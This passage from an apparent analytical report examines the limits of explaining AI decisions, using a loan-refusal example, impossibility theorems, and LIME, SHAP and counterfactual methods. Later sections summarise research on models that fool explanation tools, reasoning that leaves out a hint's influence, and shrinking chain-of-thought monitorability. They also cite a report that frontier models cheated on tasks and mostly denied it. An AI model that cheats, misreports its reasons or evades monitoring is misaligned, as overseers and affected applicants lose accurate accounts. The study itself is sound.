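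The theorem is true, but it nearly restates the definition, and it guarantees only that a simpler explanation will get at least one answer wrong. Suppose a bank's model follows the scorecard for 990,000 out of a million possible files and reverses the scorecard's decision on the other 10,000, which have nothing in common. A program for this model has to list the exceptions, which takes about 80,000 bits. The three-line scorecard leaves them out, so it is vastly simpler than the model and wrong about one file in a hundred. Most people whose files are not among the exceptions would call it a good explanation.

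Rao has a stronger result for rules chosen at random. His proof shows that an explanation up to about 18 per cent of the full table's length will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. He claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but an explanation could copy three-quarters of the table and give the more common verdict for the rest, and it would then be wrong on at most an eighth of inputs. Within the range his proof covers, the result confirms that a rule without a pattern, which no bank would want to use, has no good short summary.

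### More inputs, and explanations of one case

Credit models often use hundreds of inputs, and Rao argues that each extra input makes explanation much harder. His argument covers models in which a small change in the file cannot produce a large change in the score. He divides the range of each input into small steps, which cuts the space of possible files into boxes, and gives each box one score. With ten steps per input, three inputs produce 1,000 boxes and 20 inputs produce 10²⁰. In symbols, κ(δ) grows at most like (*L*/δ)ᵈ log(*L*/δ), where *d* is the number of inputs and *L* is the steepest rate at which the score can change.

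Rao concludes from this that the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the proof shows only that a table of boxes would be long enough, not that nothing shorter would do. A scorecard with 20 inputs assigns a score to every one of those 10²⁰ boxes in about 20 lines. Rao presents a lower limit as confirmation of the exponential growth, but the number of bits it requires grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The same kind of count as before shows that some smooth functions do need enormous descriptions, but the number of inputs alone doesn't determine whether a particular credit model is one of them.

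Rao qualifies this conclusion in another theorem. Real data rarely cover all possible files, because inputs such as income, rent and debt tend to be correlated. If data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the formula is about 10 instead of 1,000.

An explanation of a single decision can be much simpler. Rao defines the error of a *local explanation* as its worst error within some neighbourhood of one input. Rao concludes that the number of bits required does not depend on the number of inputs and grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood.

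The proof is less encouraging than the formula, because the theorem holds only for neighbourhoods in which there is almost nothing to explain. In a small enough neighbourhood, the score hardly changes, so a single number describes it well. On the loan scorecard, for example, everyone who has missed as many payments as the applicant, and whose debts differ from hers by at most 2 per cent of a year's income, scores within 0.01 of 0.73. This local explanation is short and accurate, but it gives her no reason for the refusal. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao describes a program that finds the right small region and returns its score, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store all the scores.

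A counterfactual explanation is more useful to her and doesn't depend on the theorem. It describes the results of only two runs of the model, so it would be just as short and true if the model had a trillion weights.

### Rao's three-way choice for regulators

Rao's best-known theorem for policy is that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. If developers may build models of any complexity, some models will be too complex for a person to grasp. Any explanation a person can grasp will be simpler than such a model, so by the gap theorem it must be wrong somewhere.

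The error that the theorem guarantees may occur on only one input. The theorem measures worst-case error, and when the decision is to lend or refuse, one wrong prediction counts as the largest possible error. An explanation that correctly predicted 999,999 decisions in a million would fail this test as badly as one that was always wrong. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap between the model and the explanation widens. The theorem he cites doesn't show this, because its lower limit on the error is the same however wide the gap is.

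Rao draws three policy options from the result. Regulators can restrict models to a complexity that people can follow, accept some error and set standards for it, or give up on explanations that humans can understand and look for another form of oversight. Accepting some error seems to have the fewest drawbacks for most purposes, and Rao's own proposals largely take this approach. He recommends that rules limit the complexity and error of explanations, allow less error where the risks are higher, and set different requirements for different purposes.

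This recommendation would be hard to apply literally. To know whether a requirement is feasible, a regulator would have to know κ(δ) for the model, and nobody can calculate that in general. A regulator could instead fix the form of the explanation, for instance a scorecard of at most ten lines, and measure how often the best scorecard anyone can find disagrees with the model. Even if it matches 97 per cent of decisions, the regulator still has to check who the other 3 per cent are, because most of the errors could fall on one small group of applicants.

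### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Rao's theorems start from the complexity of the model, so they leave open the possibility that a simpler model would have done the job equally well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the task. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold together:

1. The task is complex.
2. The model performs it well.
3. People can understand the explanation.
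4. The explanation is completely faithful.

They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a fixed program could read it and work out, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to every possible output. This extreme requirement excludes every counterfactual explanation and any letter that lists the main factors in a decision.

Defining what people can understand is much harder, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. People may not understand a short explanation, but shortness is still necessary, because a very long explanation is certainly useless. An impossibility proof only has to rule out one necessary condition. They estimate that a person reading at a normal speed, day and night, would read about four billion bits in a year. The weights of a model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, take up 16 billion bits in a common format. The record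 for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

A long explanation can be easy to follow if it is repetitive, like "01" repeated a million times. Suzuki and Wang argue that a repetitive explanation always has a short equivalent that describes the repetition. So if no short explanation exists, no long and repetitive one does either.

For an input *x* and an output *y*, their inequality is:

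−log₂ Q(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(*y* | *x*) + *c*

The surprisal of the right output *y*, plus the length of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with the input *x*, must be at least roughly the complexity of *y*. Surprisal is small when Q(*y* | *x*), the probability that the model gives to *y*, is high. The length of the explanation in bits is ℓ, and the complexity C(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. The bound holds up to a fixed number *c* that doesn't depend on the model. If the output is complex and the model usually gives the right output a high probability, the explanation has to be long.

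The proof uses the explanation to reconstruct the output. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities for *x*. A standard coding method, which gives likelier outputs shorter codes, then lets them specify *y* in about −log₂ Q(*y* | *x*) bits. The explanation and the code together produce *y* from *x*, so their combined length cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The remaining terms account for the extra bits needed to join the pieces together.

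The inequality sets a meaningful limit when there is one right answer that nobody could derive from the question. Suppose a bank employee asks a language model for the exact wording of clause 14 of a contract, and the model has memorised it. The model is nearly certain of the answer, so the first term is close to zero. The question does not contain the wording, so a complete explanation of what the model does with it must include the clause, and must therefore be about as long as the compressed clause.

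Most writing tasks have many acceptable answers. Suppose the employee asks for a polite letter of refusal, and the model is equally likely to produce any of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ good letters. The first term is then 4,000 bits, whichever letter it writes. If the letter's complexity is not much more than 4,000 bits, the first term already satisfies the inequality, however short the explanation is. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nothing follows about the length of the explanation if they replace complexity with entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the outputs are. They show that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, but their example is a single complicated output that occurs with certainty, much like the contract clause.

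Even at its strongest, the inequality requires little. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, since a program can contain the output and print it. For a yes-or-no decision on a loan, the output is about one bit. For a letter of 500 words, it is at most about 20,000 bits, so the inequality could at worst require an explanation as long as the letter, which takes two minutes to read. An uncompressed colour image of a million pixels takes up 24 million bits, or about two days of continuous reading. These figures are all far below the billions of bits in a model's weights. The constant *c* is negative, which lowers the requirement further. Suzuki and Wang don't calculate its size, so the inequality may require nothing for short outputs.

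Their reading speeds therefore show that nobody can read a model's weights, but the inequality doesn't show that a shorter complete explanation is impossible. They also concede that nobody can realistically compute how complex a task is. They think language is complex enough because programs could not write well until developers built very large models. That is a sensible guess about the task, and it fits the evidence about stored facts, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

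### Two causes, one set of records

Someone who understood a model completely might still be unable to explain what caused the facts behind its decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes this as a problem of *identification*, in which two accounts can fit all the evidence equally well but disagree about the cause.

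The loan applicant missed three payments. She may be careless with money, or her employer may have paid her late three times. Suppose the bank's records show missed payments and later defaults, but nothing about employers. An account in which most such borrowers are careless can predict exactly the same records as one in which most are unlucky. In the notation of Mukundan and colleagues, the joint probability of what the bank observes, *o*, and the hidden cause, *z*, is *p*(*o*) *q*(*z* | *o*). Without further assumptions, the bank can choose any *q*, meaning any way of assigning causes to records, and *p*(*o*) stays the same.

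Another million records of the same kind would not help, since both accounts would predict those too. The bank needs a different kind of evidence, such as payslips, or an assumption it can defend. The same problem arises in an epidemic, where 1,000 reported cases might mean that doctors detected a tenth of 10,000 infections or half of 2,000.

Publishing or simplifying the model doesn't solve this problem. Everyone can see that the scorecard subtracts 0.12 for three missed payments, but it doesn't show whether those payments reflect the applicant's character. Mukundan and colleagues give a hiring example: an employer may accurately predict that an applicant will leave within a year, and then tell her that she lacks diligence, which the data never measured. They argue that an institution should claim only what its evidence supports. The bank may be entitled to say that people with three missed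 payments default more often, and to refuse the loan on that basis, but it is not entitled to call the loan applicant careless.

A loan officer with the same file would be in the same position. He might say with more confidence that she is careless, but he has no more evidence for it than the model does. He could get new evidence by phoning her to ask, and an automated system could get it by letting her add an explanation to her file.

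### From the theorems to the law

Rao thinks some existing rules may be impossible to meet. One of his examples is Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. He argues this may conflict with the Act's accuracy requirement. But the wording he quotes is "sufficient transparency", and an explanation can be sufficient for a purpose without being complete. He also cites American guidance on banks' models and argues that accurate explanations of financial data with many inputs would be intractable, but that argument relies on the exponential growth that his proof doesn't establish.

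The theorems matter more for the few demands that come close to completeness, such as those of the House of Lords committee and Italy's Council of State. If a model has no short description, nobody can meet such a demand in a form that people could read. Neither Rao nor Suzuki and Wang prove that it is impossible to give the detailed account of one person's case that French law requires. No theorem rules out giving a counterfactual, or the principal reasons that American lenders must give.

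The proofs treat an explanation as a smaller copy of the model. For Rao, an explanation takes the same inputs as the model and produces similar outputs. Suzuki and Wang require it to reproduce every probability. People seldom use the word this way. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her isn't asking for a way to predict everyone else's result. The bank could tell her "You would have got the loan with only one missed payment" or "The model never receives your postcode", and neither statement is a copy of the model. The second is one line long but covers every decision the model will ever make, and it can be true however complex the model is. A judge might find it more useful than a summary that matches 97 per cent of the model's outputs.

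Short, true statements about a model may still be hard to find. For instance, checking that missed payments were the main reason for a refusal is harder than checking a counterfactual. The theorems leave open the practical question of whether existing methods can identify such reasons.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) interprets Rao's gap theorem as a trade-off between capability and explanation, and goes on to argue that the valuable part of a language model is exactly the part nobody can explain. Rao's theorem doesn't support this stronger conclusion. It guarantees that a simple explanation will miss something, but what it misses may be as worthless as the 10,000 arbitrary exceptions in the bank's model. The paper still supports interpretability research, and recommends that researchers aim for local causal understanding and reduce the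 most dangerous blind spots, without expecting to explain everything.

Premise 2 is therefore true of any sufficiently complex model, probably including large language models. It is much less certain for a credit model trained on a few dozen columns of figures, which a simpler model might match. The proofs also apply equally to people. A loan officer turns files into decisions too, and if the way he does so is complicated enough, no short account of it can be complete. A bank that uses these theorems to excuse its model therefore has to accept the same excuse for the officer.

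## How reliable current explanation methods are

No theorem rules out explaining why a bank's model refused a particular applicant. The three best-known tools, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, date from 2016 and 2017. In a survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, British financial firms relied most on SHAP and on feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs. Each tool calculates what its designers intended, but the tools answer different questions, and a refusal letter that answers one question can easily mislead an applicant who asked another.

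### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a neural network, which also gives the loan applicant a score of 0.73. Nobody can follow the network's calculation, but the bank can run it on as many altered copies of her file as it likes. Here are the scores for twelve versions of the file that differ only in missed payments and debts:

| Missed payments | Debts of $12,000 | Debts of $8,000 | Debts of $4,000 |
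|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 (her file) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The bank still lends only at 0.80 or above. The network has learned to rate people who have never missed a payment as much safer than everyone else. Missed payments after the first barely change its rating.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the network with a simple formula that only has to hold for files close to hers. The program makes altered copies of her file, runs the network on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. Real programs make hundreds or thousands of copies, but the method can be illustrated with four versions that combine two or three missed payments with debts of $8,000 or $12,000. The formula that fits their scores subtracts 0.01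 for each missed payment and 0.04 for each $4,000 of debt, so the bank would name her debts as the main reason.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a *feature attribution* method, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. It uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The calculation needs a *baseline* to compare the applicant with. Suppose the bank picks a person with no missed payments and $4,000 of debts, whose score of 0.95 is 0.22 higher than the applicant's.

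The program turns the baseline file into hers one input at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each input. If the missed payments change first, the score drops by 0.14 (from 0.95 to 0.81), and the debts then take off another 0.08. If the debts change first, they take off 0.06, and the missed payments then take off 0.16. The averages are:

- missed payments: (−0.14 − 0.16) / 2 = −0.15
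- debts: (−0.08 − 0.06) / 2 = −0.07

The two shares add up to the gap of 0.22, and this time missed payments account for about two-thirds of it. Two inputs have only two possible orders, but 20 inputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so real programs try only a sample of the orders.

A counterfactual program usually looks for the smallest change that would have got her the loan. The table contains two candidates. With debts of $4,000 she would have scored 0.81, and with no missed payments 0.89. Which change is smaller depends on how the bank weighs $8,000 of debt against three missed payments. Knowing about the debt is more useful to her, since she can repay it but can't undo a missed payment. But that explanation holds only for the current network, which the bank may have retrained by the time she has saved the money.

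The bank could therefore send the applicant three different letters, all of them accurate. A letter based on LIME, which describes the effect of small changes to her file, would give her debts as the main reason. One based on Shapley values, which divide up the difference between her score and another applicant's, would give her missed payments. One based on the counterfactual, which describes the result of one particular change, would say that debts of $4,000 would have been low enough for approval.

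She can reach wrong conclusions if she uses one of these answers for another purpose. If she extends the LIME formula to a file with no missed payments, she gets 0.76 and concludes that a clean record would not have helped, but the network would have given her 0.89. If she reads the Shapley value of −0.15 as 0.05 per missed payment, she will think that having one missed payment instead of three would have raised her score to 0.83, but the network would have given her 0.75. She could not have made these mistakes with the old scorecard, because each missed payment lowered every applicant's score by 0.04.

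*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) sorts the explanations a company might send to a customer into four styles. An *input influence* explanation lists the factors and how strongly each one counted, as LIME and Shapley values do. A *sensitivity* explanation describes what would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does. A *case-based* explanation describes the most similar customer in the company's past data. A *demographic* explanation gives statistics about people in the same categories, such as how many borrowers with three missed payments repaid in full.

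None of the three tools produces explanations in the last two styles, which a bank can draw from its records. These explanations can be accurate, but they describe other borrowers, and the bank could send them without running the network on her file.

In three experiments, Binns and colleagues asked people how just they found automated decisions. The style of explanation affected their judgments mainly when they saw several styles. A refused applicant usually gets only one explanation, so she may not notice that another style would have given her a different impression of the decision.

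### Settings that change the answer

Each method also has settings, and in this example the top-ranked factor depends on them. If LIME weights all twelve versions in the table equally, its formula subtracts about 0.046 for each missed payment and 0.038 for each $4,000 of debt, so missed payments now rank above debt instead of below it.

The order of the Shapley values reverses just as easily. If the baseline person has one missed payment instead of none, the gap to the applicant is 0.10, of which missed payments account for 0.02 and debts for 0.08. Missed payments therefore account for 68 per cent of the gap or 20 per cent, depending on whom the bank compares her with. SHAP programs usually compare her with a sample of past applicants, so the result depends on who is in the sample.

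This makes some official examples of good explanations look weaker. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote one from international guidance for insurers, in which a customer learns that her driving history had a "40% impact" on her premium, her vehicle 30% and her location 20%. These figures mean very little unless the insurer also states the baseline, even though they seem precise.

The same paper lists instability among the known limits of these tools, because a small change in the data can lead to a drastically different explanation. Some of this instability comes from the model. An applicant with one missed payment and debts of $12,000 scores 0.75, almost the same as the woman in the example, but he is right next to the big jump in the table. A narrow LIME formula around his file would subtract about 0.135 for a missed payment and 0.035 for $4,000 of debt, so he would be told that his main problem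 was missed payments, while she would be told it was debts. The explanations differ because the network responds very differently to small changes in the two files. But LIME also chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different lists for reasons unrelated to the network.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Calculating a Shapley value involves removing inputs and putting other values in their place. One version of SHAP chooses replacements that are realistic given the rest of the file. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two papers showing that this version can attribute a large share of the output to an irrelevant input. If people with large debts tend to live in certain postcodes, for example, it can attribute part of the output to the postcode even though the network ignores it. Another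 version avoids this by choosing replacements without regard to the rest of the file, but it tests the network on files that no real person could have, such as one with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The researchers also interviewed data scientists who used such methods at work. Many had encountered these disagreements, and they tended to settle them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

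### When the bank wants a particular answer

A data scientist who gets two different explanations of the same decision can report both, but a bank that expects a complaint has a reason to report only the one that is easier to defend. The method's rules allow this, and the applicant has nothing to compare the bank's list of reasons with, because no method yields a single true list. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an argument that post hoc methods are ineffective whenever the two sides have opposing interests.

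A dishonest bank could go further and design its model to fool the explanation program. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered files, many of which combine values that seldom occur together. The researchers therefore trained a detector to tell real files from altered ones. Their model decided on a forbidden ground if the detector classed a file as real, and otherwise followed a harmless rule. In a test on German credit records, the forbidden ground was gender and the harmless rule used the size of the loan instalments relative to income. The model discriminated against real applicants, while the explanation programs tended to report the harmless factor. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

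An auditor would have a better chance of catching this model by taking real files and changing only the gender. Such files look like any others, so the detector has little to distinguish them by. Counterfactuals are also harder to fake, because anyone with access to the model can check one by running it. But the bank can still choose which true counterfactuals to disclose. It could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, without mentioning that she would also have got it with smaller debts.

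### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about SHAP that is more worrying than any of these examples. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness* means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this file and its average output for the baseline.
- *Linearity* means that if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

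SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the file. People often choose these methods because they have such properties.

Completeness can mislead even when a model has only one input. Suppose the baseline person has no missed payments and scores 0.95, and the applicant has three and scores 0.73. Completeness then requires missed payments to get an attribution of −0.22, however the model scores people with one or two. If the score falls steadily with each missed payment, one fewer would have raised the applicant's score. If it instead falls to 0.70 at two missed payments and rises to 0.73 at three, one fewer would have lowered her score, but the attribution would still be −0.22.

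The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses an attribution to choose between two hypotheses about a model, for example that raising an input raises the score or that it lowers the score. Call the chance of recognising the first hypothesis when it is true the specificity, and the chance of recognising the second the sensitivity. For the least favourable models that fit each hypothesis, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that:

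specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which reaches this limit. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant's file and any chosen attribution. It keeps the model's behaviour near the file fixed and changes the model further away until it produces that attribution. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to small changes in her file and still have identical attributions.

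The theorem assumes a type of model flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are, and a baseline that includes some files unlike hers. It doesn't apply to linear models such as the scorecard. It also describes only the worst case. If no bank's model looks like the ones in the proof, SHAP might still work well, though there is no guarantee that it will.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested how well attributions predict whether raising an input raises a model's output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that input. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of ordinary tables (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared each network's response with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing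 in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain slope of the model sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

These networks were small and the datasets standard, so SHAP might work better on a bank's model. But the result makes it hard to justify using SHAP to advise people on what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials in which medical researchers made a similar inference. The researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival, but a value near zero doesn't show that.

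The theorem still allows one use of Shapley values, which is to divide the gap between the applicant and the baseline person. The −0.15 for missed payments is a correct share of that gap, and American credit law requires something close to this kind of division. For its baseline, a lender could use either applicants who only just passed or all applicants, since the official commentary accepts both comparison groups. The resulting list would be a defensible statement of what set the applicant apart, as long as nobody presents it as advice.

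For other purposes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model until it is answered. In one of their examples, the question is whether a change of 5 per cent in a group of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never detect one that wasn't there, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. This takes little computing time for a small credit model. The bank needs only one run to check the claim that debts of $4,000 would have been low enough.

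### Reasons in a language model's own words

LIME and SHAP produce numbers that someone has to turn into a letter explaining the decision, while a language model can write the letter itself. Many recent models also produce *visible reasoning*, or chain of thought, which is text written while working towards an answer. This seems to solve the problem of post hoc explanation, because the reasons come before the decision and appear to lead to it.

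To test whether a model explains its reasoning accurately, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably changed its answer, and an accurate explanation should mention it. By 2023, researchers had shown that models often left such influences out of their explanations.

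In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported better results for models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of the cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Later that year, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tested R1 with six types of hint and found a rate of only 39 per cent, and 25 per cent for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the two figures for R1 shows how much the result depends on the choice of hints and on what counts as mentioning one.

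Young repeated the Anthropic test on a much larger scale. He put 498 questions to 12 models whose weights are public, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The visible reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of such cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. Training method mattered more than model size. Overall, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and hints about what someone else believed (53.9 per cent).

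A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This is the finding that matters most for an applicant, because a bank that keeps the reasoning on file and sends out only the answer would be leaving out the text more likely to acknowledge the hint.

These percentages are rough. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A single faithfulness score for a model can also hide large differences between types of hint. In a study Young cites, which tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

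*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions, which avoids the objection that planted hints are artificial. One sign of unfaithfulness it describes is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. A bank would see this if it asked whether applicant A was a safer borrower than B, then whether B was safer than A, and got a well-argued yes both times. Models trained to reason did better but were still not entirely faithful.

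A loan file can easily contain something like a planted hint, such as a branch manager's note that he expects a refusal. Given these results, the bank could not rely on the model's text to show that the note had changed the decision. It could find out by running the file again without the note.

### What a model's reasons are still good for

An account can leave things out and still be informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, examines whether someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. Reading the reasoning worked better than watching only the model's actions, and the leading models could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way. Longer reasoning was usually more revealing. The Anthropic study measured something different, whether the reasoning mentioned a hint, and found that reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average.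 The two findings are compatible because a long text gives a reader more chances to notice that something is wrong but can still omit the hint that changed the answer.

Stated reasons also help people predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a prediction test and applies it to 18 leading models and about 7,000 altered cases. Observers who had read a model's explanation predicted its later answers substantially better than those who had not. They also did better with the model's own explanations than with those that other models, even stronger ones, had written for it. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were badly misleading.

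This is the best evidence that a model's reasons contain real information about how it decides, but it is an average. An error rate of 5 to 15 per cent may be tolerable for a developer who wants to learn how a model tends to behave. An applicant, however, has only one letter and can't tell whether it is misleading.

Asking a model about its conduct afterwards is even less reliable when the honest answer would be awkward. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

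### Hard problems without visible working

Visible reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, because the steps must then contain much of what led to the answer. But models need written steps less and less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

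The institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take the student about six minutes.

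Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, traced part of the cause at OpenAI to text prediction, which a model learns first. The better it becomes at predicting ordinary text, the more it can later work out without writing anything down. Some changes to the design of the network have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. Developers want models that predict text better, so they are unlikely to reverse the trend by accident.

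Skill at mathematics doesn't translate directly into skill at judging loans, but a loan officer can decide many applications in well under 40 minutes. A model that can do 40 minutes of human work without writing out its reasoning could decide a routine application before writing anything. Its visible reasoning would then be closer to a post hoc explanation than it looks.

Training might counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and it helped in all three. In models without that problem, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. Reasoning that predicts an answer is not necessarily faithful, because it may not describe what caused the answer, but it would still be more useful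 to someone who has to rely on it.

### Tracing the calculation itself

The remaining option is to examine what the model computes instead of what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short questions. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the network, then diagrammed which internal features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

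In one example, the model added 36 and 59. One path in the network computed the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is plausible and gives the right answer, but the model had not used it.

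Tracing can also support a claim about causes. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The experiment supports a mechanistic explanation that people can understand.

Tracing gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and a question of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. OpenAI's sparse models are easier to interpret, but they are small, and their best-understood parts do very simple tasks. Tracing can sometimes settle a specific question, such as whether a feature for a particular state affected an answer. It cannot yet supply the reasons for a decision about a 20-page loan file, let alone for thousands of such decisions a day.

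### Which legal requests the methods can meet

The counterfactual that the CJEU suggested in the Austrian phone contract case is the easiest request to satisfy, since the company only has to run its model on altered data. However, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. A bank that uses one would have to run both the original and the altered file many times and compare how often each leads to a refusal.

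The principal reasons that American lenders must give are harder to establish, but a lender can do it for a credit model with a few dozen inputs. It has to choose a comparison group before seeing the results, calculate each factor's share, and run the model directly to check that the factors it names lowered the score. A lender that runs SHAP with the default settings and reports the top four factors has done none of this checking, and would struggle to show that it had given the real reasons.

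The lender would struggle more to explain the decisions of a language model that reads bank statements and letters. Such a model has no fixed list of inputs whose influence can be measured, and the explanations it generates for its decisions are too unreliable to serve as proof. The lender could delete or change parts of the file to test for particular influences, but only those it had thought of. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 observation by Singapore's financial regulator that there were no established methods for explaining the output of generative AI.

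If the "main elements" of a decision in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act are the factors that most affected the score, a company can identify them for a credit model in the same way as an American lender. But the Article doesn't specify a method or a baseline, so the company can choose the settings that rank the least embarrassing factor first.

None of the methods can describe how an opaque model works in the detail that French public authorities owe to individuals, or give the full account that the House of Lords committee wanted. They also can't provide "the procedure and principles actually applied", if courts come to read that phrase as a description of the mechanism. Counterfactuals and attributions show how the output varies with the input, and they would be the same for two networks that computed the same outputs in entirely different ways. Premise 2 of the equal-opacity argument is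 therefore right about complete accounts, in practice as well as in theory. But an applicant who asks a specific question about a credit model, such as whether smaller debts would have got her the loan, can get a true answer today if the bank is willing to rerun the model.

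## Whether simpler models avoid the problem

A bank that used the three-line scorecard would not need LIME or SHAP, because the applicant could read the whole model. If models that simple were always accurate enough, nobody would need an opaque one, and the limits of explanation would hardly matter. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for using simple models in high-stakes decisions.

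### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "explanation" for a second model that imitates a black box. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the explanation matched the black box completely, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. So an explanation that is simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases.
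3. People who rely on it will sometimes be misled, and cannot tell when.
4. For many high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model is about as accurate as a black box.
5. So organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions, since these need no separate explanation.

The first two steps reach the same result as Rao's gap theorem, without the mathematics. For the third step, Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. It is wrong for one applicant in ten, and no applicant knows whether hers is wrong. Rudin adds that people then cannot trust the black box either. That doesn't follow, because a bank can compare a model's scores with what borrowers later repaid, whether or not anyone can explain the scores.

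An imitation can also predict the model's outputs well and still misdescribe how it works. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in American data. An imitation that used race instead might be fairly accurate, but it would attribute a black defendant's high risk score to his race even if the model never received that information. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake in 2016, when it accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, of racial bias.

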